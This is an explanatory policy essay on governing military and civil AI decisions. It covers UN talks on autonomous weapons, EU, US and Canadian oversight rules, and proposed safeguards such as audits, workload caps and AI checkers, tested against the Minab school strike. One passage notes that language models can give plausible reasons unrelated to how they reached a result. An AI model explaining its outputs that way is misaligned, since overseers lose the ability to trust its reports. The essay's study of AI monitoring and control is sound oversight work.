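In 2023 the parties told their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding, according to a mandate reprinted by the United Nations (2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Under the agreed two-level approach, as Germany's foreign ministry describes it, states would ban fully autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control and regulate other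 weapons with autonomous functions.

Critics thought the experts had left out too much. heise online's *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the elements lack provisions on whether a weapon is predictable and reliable and whether investigators can trace what it did. They also leave out the use of AI to select targets, as in Gaza. Campaigners add that negotiators have given too little attention to governments that might use such weapons against their own people.

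Pressure for a treaty grew in October 2026, when the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

The committee had passed a milder text in 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In that version, the UN General Assembly asked the treaty's parties only to work towards finishing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text was more demanding, yet seven more states voted for it. But these resolutions aren't binding, and even a large majority in the General Assembly can't overrule a single objection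 when the treaty's parties meet in Geneva.

The treaty's review conference opened there on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Forty-two states had jointly backed moving towards negotiations in September 2025, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready for negotiations, 66 of them parties to the treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries eventually supported binding rules.

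The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the American and Russian position to wanting fewer limits on developing these weapons. The two governments argue that existing law is enough, and a state with no plans to build the weapons could oppose a treaty for the same reason. Germany took a middle position. It was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but didn't rule out supporting a different mandate that everyone could accept.

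The parties compromised on wording and a deadline, giving the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, or "develop" one in some reports. The United States had wanted five years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The president said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to ban and which they can only regulate.

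The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Anews reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but governments will decide at the end of the two years and could choose a political declaration instead. Even a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 will still have a veto in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity. The experts have progressed from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself, but no state has made any concessions yet. Russia used the consensus rule to stop the conference from reviewing how well states follow the existing protocols.

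States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. They would get stronger rules sooner. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without the armies most likely to use these weapons.

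### European law on decisions made by software alone

Civil authorities in Europe are bound by Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

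Governments mostly rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions authorised by law, because they can pass the law themselves. Article 22 therefore doesn't stop a state from sending automatic speeding fines. Under Article 22, a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which decided fraud cases on its own, would have needed a law that properly protected the people accused of fraud.

An agency might also try to stay outside Article 22 by having an official review the decision, but under guidance from European data protection authorities, that official must have the authority and competence to change it. An Amsterdam appeals court took the same approach in 2023, when it treated the human role in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts as little more than symbolic.

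The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A bank had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision.

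The judges worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, and the bank would have duties but couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so the score largely determined the bank's decision.

A welfare office that buys fraud scores from a company and nearly always acts on them is in much the same position as the bank. The Dutch childcare model is a harder case, because its scores only determined which claims officials examined. A court might hold that officials who hurriedly marked claims as fraudulent relied strongly on the score, but the parents would have had to prove it.

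Proving reliance is difficult. The judgment doesn't define how strong the reliance has to be, and a high approval rate doesn't prove it. A claimant would need to know how often officials rejected incorrect recommendations, and only the agency has the records to calculate that.

A second judgment helps people understand decisions against them. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result of her credit check.

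Giving a person who was refused a complicated formula isn't enough, because she couldn't use it to work out the reason for the refusal. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either. The court suggested telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell a claimant that its software would not have flagged her if she had reported the same income in two consecutive months. She could then check whether her income figures were right.

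Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights. National law can't automatically favor the trade secret, which is a stricter rule than many suppliers to governments are used to.

Both rulings still depend on Article 22. If an official makes a real decision after reading the software's advice, the claimant loses this right to an explanation of the software's logic, even if that advice misled the official.

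### The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases, because its duties apply to "high-risk" AI whether or not a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include deciding who receives benefits, assessing asylum claims, helping judges interpret the law and many kinds of police work. For most of these systems, someone harmed by a decision that relied on the AI can ask the agency to explain what part it played.

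The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The Act names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers stay aware of it. The agency that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

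When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is a much stronger check than a single approval, provided the second person doesn't know the first one's answer. But a country whose law treats the requirement as disproportionate can exempt its police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to arrest or deport someone because of a wrong match.

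These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Ministers who bought a risk model in 2025 could therefore leave office before the duties applied to it.

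The Act also has exceptions for systems that play a minor part. AI that only prepares material for someone else's assessment may not count as high-risk, unless it profiles people. A tool like the British Home Office's interview summariser might qualify if an EU country used it, even though officials who never open the full transcript would depend on it heavily.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. The ban is useful against the crudest systems, but a police force could respond by adding facts to the file without changing whom it investigates.

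### American and Canadian agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, is still the main set of rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. It applies stricter standards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. These standards apply even if an official signs the decision, as long as the AI's output was a principal basis for it. Here the memorandum resembles the SCHUFA judgment more than the text of Article 22 of the GDPR.

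Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who use it, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct important work. The memorandum is also an instruction from one part of the executive to another. A claimant probably can't sue for a breach of the memorandum alone, and a president can replace it, as the Trump administration replaced the Biden version.

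Canada's federal directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects and the data. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, where the effects are small or fairly easy to reverse, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse.

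The department must publish its assessment, tell people that software is involved, explain decisions to them and let them challenge the result. Journalists and legal aid offices can then examine the assessment before complaints arrive, which Australians couldn't do when Robodebt began. But departments assess themselves, and a department in a hurry has a reason to choose answers that produce a low level. Requiring a human decision at the upper levels also guarantees less than it seems to, since Michigan made false accusations even in cases where staff had played some part.

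### Security exemptions and secrecy

A state can avoid most of the civil rules on AI by using the software for a security purpose. The EU's AI Act applies when a police force uses facial recognition to find a burglar, but not when an intelligence service uses the same program exclusively for national security. The purpose matters more than the agency, so the Act covers software that an army shares with the police when the police use it to investigate ordinary crime.

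One argument for national security exemptions is that a spy agency that published its error rates might help foreign agents avoid detection. But governments decide first whether something concerns national security, and they have a reason to interpret the phrase broadly. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about surveillance data, that merely invoking national security doesn't put a measure beyond EU law. A court can apply that principle only if somebody learns about a program and sues.

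American security agencies may get rules closer to the civilian ones. The White House ordered a policy for AI in national security systems that should match M-25-21 as far as "appropriate". It also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules will be secret. An official's superiors or a congressional committee with clearance can still hold her accountable for breaking a secret rule, but the people she harmed can't, because they don't know what the rule required.

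### Who sets the workload

Current rules cover a reviewer's competence and authority reasonably well, but they cover time much less. The AI Act requires both competence and authority, the American memorandum requires training, and Directive 3000.09 requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

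Suppose a European welfare office gives a well-trained official full authority to reject its software's recommendations, then sends her 400 cases a day. Working eight hours without a break, she has 72 seconds for each. A court might decide that this isn't effective oversight, or that the office failed to give her the support the EU AI Act requires. But someone would first have to sue, and until then the office could show an inspector her training certificate and job description as evidence of compliance.

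The Pentagon's monthly reports on cycle time push officers to decide faster. The public rules don't require anyone to report how long officers spent on each target or how many wrong recommendations they stopped. If a strike goes wrong, investigators may find no record of who decided that the officer would have a minute to approve it.

Other laws do put this kind of duty on the employer. The EU generally limits lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day and makes them take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The haulage company must plan routes that allow this, and it is liable if its drivers break the limits. An instrument in the cab records the hours, so an inspector can check them without relying on the driver or the company.

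## How oversight could keep pace with fast systems

A few writers think governments could act faster and be more accountable if they redesigned oversight, partly by using AI to do the checking. Most people expect accountability to slow governments down, as a limit on how many targets an officer may approve in a day would slow attacks.

### The Fourth Settlement

Caputo (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Caputo, a law professor, thinks American civil agencies have been in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887. New technology creates problems that only expert agencies can solve, but judges, legislators and voters can't follow what the experts do.

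His history starts with the railways. In 1871 one train ran into another near Boston and killed 29 people, and an investigation found that the railway company had broken no existing law. Congress created an expert railway commission in 1887. The courts resisted it at first, but later checked only whether it had held proper hearings and had enough evidence, not whether its decisions were wise.

The agencies of the 1930s worked on a much larger scale. One used punch cards to register 26 million workers for pensions in four months. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 made agencies follow set procedures and let courts review the results. By the 1980s, environmental agencies relied on computer models that few judges understood. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted during one such case that when he got so confused, he went with the agency.

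Each of these three settlements let the government do more but left judges checking the paperwork instead of the decision, and the paperwork then grew. The government recently took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, a process that included processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation.

The Supreme Court has responded by moving power to people whom voters can identify. In June 2026, for example, it let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Caputo accepts that this clarifies who is responsible. But the government loses expertise, and a voter who knows that the president is responsible still can't tell why an agency refused her benefits.

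Caputo thinks AI could raise both capability and accountability by reducing the effort it takes to understand decisions. A judge could use a model to find which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and a claimant could get a specific explanation instead of a form letter. Checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it, and one audit can cover every decision a system makes.

He also says he would be wrong if the cost of audits rose as fast as the complexity of the systems, because his plan would then just add another layer of paperwork. A $1 million annual audit would add $1 to each decision if the system decided a million claims a year, and ten cents if it decided ten million. But an agency that replaced its model every month, and needed a new audit each time, would pay twelve times as much.

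Robodebt is a problem for his diagnosis. The scheme divided a person's annual salary by 26, which any judge could understand, but it still lasted four years because officials hid the legal advice against it. Better explanations help only when an agency is willing to give true ones or someone can force it to.

### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo would therefore make agencies keep a file on each AI system they rely on for rules or individual decisions. This "Model and System Dossier" would become part of the record that courts examine. Among other things, it would set out:

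- what the system does, whether a person reviews its output, and how often reviewers use their discretion;
- where its data came from, and what is missing from them;
- how often it is wrong, including for particular groups, and how it fails when testers try to break it;
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse;
- every change to the system, and the reason;
- who owns it and who can authorise changes;
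- what the supplier refuses to disclose.

A program that sorts the post would need very little of this, while one that recommends refusing disability benefits would need nearly all of it. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classified 445 as "high-impact", so the number of long dossiers should be manageable.

Two rules would go with the Dossier. First, if an update significantly changed the results, the reasons behind them or the people affected, the agency would have to give notice and explain the likely effects. Second, if the agency had passed an independent audit, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though a claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw. Caputo calls this second rule "deference to audit", and it would give agencies an incentive to test their systems properly.

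This rule would also make a bad audit more harmful. Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after officials misled him, and under the rule his mistake might have made the scheme harder to challenge in court. Caputo can reply that claimants could have used the error rates and method in the Dossier to rebut the presumption, but only if officials had filled it in honestly. Caputo suggests that inspectors general and Congress's auditors check the agencies' own audit units, which may miss the same problems as the teams they review, and accepts that these outside bodies would need more technical staff.

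### Using AI to argue against a strike

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, October 2026), Summers applies a similar idea to war. He accepts that Western armies can't attack at machine speed and keep their present form of review, so he wants them to redesign the review.

Summers starts from British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. An enemy commander might be a lawful target but also be in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire, and killing him would probably end the talks. Summers thinks no algorithm can settle whether such a strike would be wise, but software could make sure that somebody considers the question. He proposes using AI as a "live red team", a permanent critic that tests each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic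 criteria. It could also find precedents and warn of objections from allies.

Caputo proposes a similar limit. He would let AI match facts to clear rules, but on questions of value he wants it only to show the choices and who would gain or lose.

Summers acknowledges that software may already have determined which options the commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved. He treats these difficulties as "design requirements" rather than objections, which is fair only if engineers can meet them. No army seems to have published a trial of such a critic.

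### Seven designs compared

The last column below assumes that the published accounts of the strike on the school in Minab are correct.

| Design | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | Evidence | At Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits approved in advance | Actions that nobody would have authorised | Missed opportunities | Good for simple weapons, thin for targeting software | Could have stopped the strike |
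| Caps on decisions per reviewer | Approvals too fast to involve any checking | Fewer decisions or more staff | Indirect | Might have stopped it |
| AI checkers | Mistakes that other data would reveal | False alarms, misplaced trust | Early reports without error rates | Could have stopped it, with separate data |
| Records that allow reconstruction | Disputes about what happened | Staff time, security risks | Good for finding causes | Could only have explained it |
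| A named official | Each office assuming that another is checking | Blame for someone with too little power | Mostly from other fields | Might have stopped it |
| Independent investigation | The same mistake happening again | Time, embarrassment | Good in aviation | Could only have explained it |
| Automatic expiry | Emergency rules becoming permanent | Repeated votes, gaps in powers | Mixed | Neither |

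### Limits that a commander can't click past

A targeting system could keep a building off the target list until somebody has checked it against a recent image. The Pentagon may have had a similar safeguard. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings about outdated Iranian records. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on an Iranian school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

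If CNN's sources are right, the software detected at least part of the problem. A warning relies on a busy commander to stop the process, whereas a limit, like a trading halt, stops it even if she wants to continue.

If 200 of 1,000 entries were too old and each took a team 30 minutes to check, twenty teams would finish in five hours. That can be too long when the target is a missile launcher about to move, but not when it is a building. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have checked the old entries before it began or left those sites for the second day.

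The limit should depend on the age of the evidence, not the date of the last review. Officials had reviewed the school building several times after 2019 without correcting the database. If each review had reset the date on the entry, the old information would have looked current.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". On his account, the Pentagon's existing standards might have been enough if commanders had followed them.

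### Caps on each reviewer's workload

A cap on how many decisions one officer may approve in a shift would prevent the least visible failure, in which the officer signs everything without checking any of it. The evidence for caps is indirect, because it comes from studies of time pressure and from other jobs, such as driving lorries.

A cap would have given the reviewer at Minab time, but she also needed recent evidence. She would probably have seen the playground in a recent satellite photograph, but she could have studied the old database entry for an hour and still approved the strike. A cap might also have helped by making commanders prioritize targets, though nobody knows whether this site would have stayed on a shorter list.

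Caps slow an army down, which may help its enemy. Supporters of caps can reply that an army could exempt defences against incoming missiles and hire more reviewers for everything else. The Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm once had about 200 people, according to Straight Arrow News. If each cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost about $40 million a year, the price of 20 Tomahawk missiles at $2 million each. Training enough good reviewers would probably be harder than paying them.

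Commanders could also evade a cap by counting a base with 40 buildings as one decision. And somebody has to check that reviewers use the extra time. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve cases faster than anyone could read them, which is a good test. He also treats an official who never rejects a recommendation as evidence that review isn't working. That test is less reliable when the software is accurate. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors in her first 100 cases. A fairer test would be to plant known errors among her cases and see whether she catches them.

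### AI that checks AI

The argument for AI checkers is that people can't review everything. Caputo notes that agencies make millions of decisions a year and that outsiders never look at most of them. A second AI system could examine every decision and send the doubtful ones to a person. It is therefore often fair to compare AI review with no review at all. In war, a checker could also work in parallel with the planners, so it might add very little delay.

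Faster oversight could catch human mistakes as well as software ones. Two weeks after the Minab strike, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

The strongest objection is that a checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 30 because of old database entries and 20 for other reasons. A checker that uses the same database might catch 16 of the 20 but none of the 30, so 34 errors would get through. A checker with separate data that caught 80% of each kind would let 10 through.

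A checker that relied on the Pentagon's database would have repeated the target list's error and identified the school as a naval facility. One that used public maps or commercial satellite images would have had a good chance of finding the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want targets checked against services like Google Maps. Palantir's new function for re-examining intelligence has reportedly found anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors it misses or how many valid targets it wrongly flags.

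Separate data may not be enough if both models picked up the same flaws in training. An army could reduce that risk by using models from different developers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. One company's model could now check another's. But Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon hasn't made a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models, so it may not know which checker to trust.

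A checker can also make people careless. Some Centcom staff thought that Maven was already looking for outdated intelligence, and a real checker would give them more reason to stop looking for it themselves. Commanders who ignored one warning could ignore a second. An AI checker would have been most useful at Minab if doubtful targets had been kept off the list until a named person wrote down why they were safe to attack.

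### Records that somebody reads

Good records let investigators establish what people knew when they decided. Summers gives the example of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If a model recommends a target and nobody can trace how it reached that recommendation, the next review may not be able to reconstruct the decision.

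The log should therefore record the data the system used, the system's version and the time each person spent on the case. It shouldn't rely on the model's explanation. Caputo warns that language models can produce plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the result, and wants agencies to check each cited fact against the file.

A log of the Minab decision could only have explained it afterward. The analyst's 2019 note was also a record, and it didn't save anyone. The Dossier might have helped a little more, because it would have required the Pentagon to record where Maven's data came from. An auditor might then have asked why analysts' notes didn't reach the main database.

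Caputo proposes giving people outside the agency access to secret records through a protective order, which would let a judge and the claimant's experts see a supplier's secrets but not publish them. He thinks that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights. A protective order is a good solution for welfare offices but does much less for targeting, because the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review don't cover decisions that commanders make in the field in wartime. Congressional committees with security clearance are the most realistic substitute, but the Pentagon has kept the Minab report from Congress.

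### A named official answerable for the system

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, quote an old IBM training manual's warning that "a computer can never be held accountable". A government could respond by naming one official to answer for each system. That official would have to know what the software checks and what it doesn't.

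Nobody seems to have been in charge of Maven's data before Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that Palantir's contracts left the quality of the data to the government, but that people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users of such systems can develop expectations that differ from the terms. An official in charge of the data might have corrected those expectations, or at least found out that nobody was checking for old entries.

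Naming her as the person responsible would not have been enough to save the school. She would also have needed the power to hold back targets even when her superiors were in a hurry. Without that power, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

Airlines offer a useful model. European rules make each airline appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to make sure the company can pay for and carry out everything the safety rules require. The equivalent for a targeting system would be a general with her own budget and staff. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, by contrast, makes the reliability of AI one of its four main aims without saying which office is responsible for it or providing any money, as Kane and Chaudhry point out.

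### Investigators who don't need permission to publish

An investigation starts after the harm, so it could not have stopped the strike on Minab, but it can prevent a similar strike if somebody acts on its findings. The Pentagon did this after the Kabul strike, when it expanded its civilian-harm teams.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Minab investigation began in March. The investigators came from outside Centcom, but they gave their findings to Centcom, the command that had carried out the strike. An American official told CNN that the delay since then was due to further inquiries, because the failures went back years and involved many people. That is plausible, but officials also set aside a separate review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, saying that the two couldn't run at the same time. According to Egypt Independent, a source told CNN that this review wouldn't have settled who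 was at fault but could have provided evidence.

Investigators need to control when they publish, as well as be independent of the people they question. Under international rules on air accidents, investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish the final one within a year if they can. If they can't, they should issue a progress statement on each anniversary. An army would have to remove some secrets from such a report, but it could still disclose that a database was out of date, since Iran has presumably worked that out already.

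### Powers that expire

In an emergency, a government may let software act with fewer checks. If that permission has an expiry date, officials must decide again later, when they know more and are less frightened. An expiry date could not have helped at Minab, because the strike came on the first day of the war.

The United States carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace. If commanders relaxed the checks because they had to hit 1,000 targets at once, that reason had mostly gone within a week or two. A rule that restored the full checks after seven days, unless a senior official renewed the exception in writing, could have mattered from then on and would have had very little downside.

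An expiry date is a stronger safeguard when the people who use a power have to ask somebody else to extend it. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. By contrast, three surveillance powers introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 needed renewal by Congress, and they lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to agree. However, requiring someone else's approval also means that a useful power can lapse because politicians are arguing about something unrelated.

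### Governments that switch the safeguards off

All seven designs depend on a government willing to keep them. In 2019 Congress passed a law directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, The Public's Radio reports. The law wasn't enough to protect the civilian-harm teams from Hegseth, whom ProPublica describes as making "lethality" a top priority.

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could also waive most of these designs. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, and Hegseth's supporters can argue that slow procedures also get soldiers killed. But the board makes it easy to remove a good rule along with the bad ones. A limit on the age of targeting data, for example, would last only as long as the board allowed, unless Congress had made it law.

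Summers replies that restraint is in a government's own interest. He thinks it holds alliances together and keeps voters supporting a war, and that commanders who get a strike wrong risk their careers and perhaps their freedom. This may persuade a government that needs allies, but it is less persuasive after Minab, where nobody is known to have faced a court.

Caputo relies on an incentive instead, in which agencies that accept audits would win more court cases. This works as long as judges can overrule the agency, but it would have little influence on a commander whom no court can review. Caputo admits that politics may prevent his proposed settlement.

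More crudely, Congress could set a minimum number of civilian-harm staff in the defence budget and withhold other funds until the Pentagon hired them. It did something similar in December 2025, when it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave committees the unedited videos of its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs.
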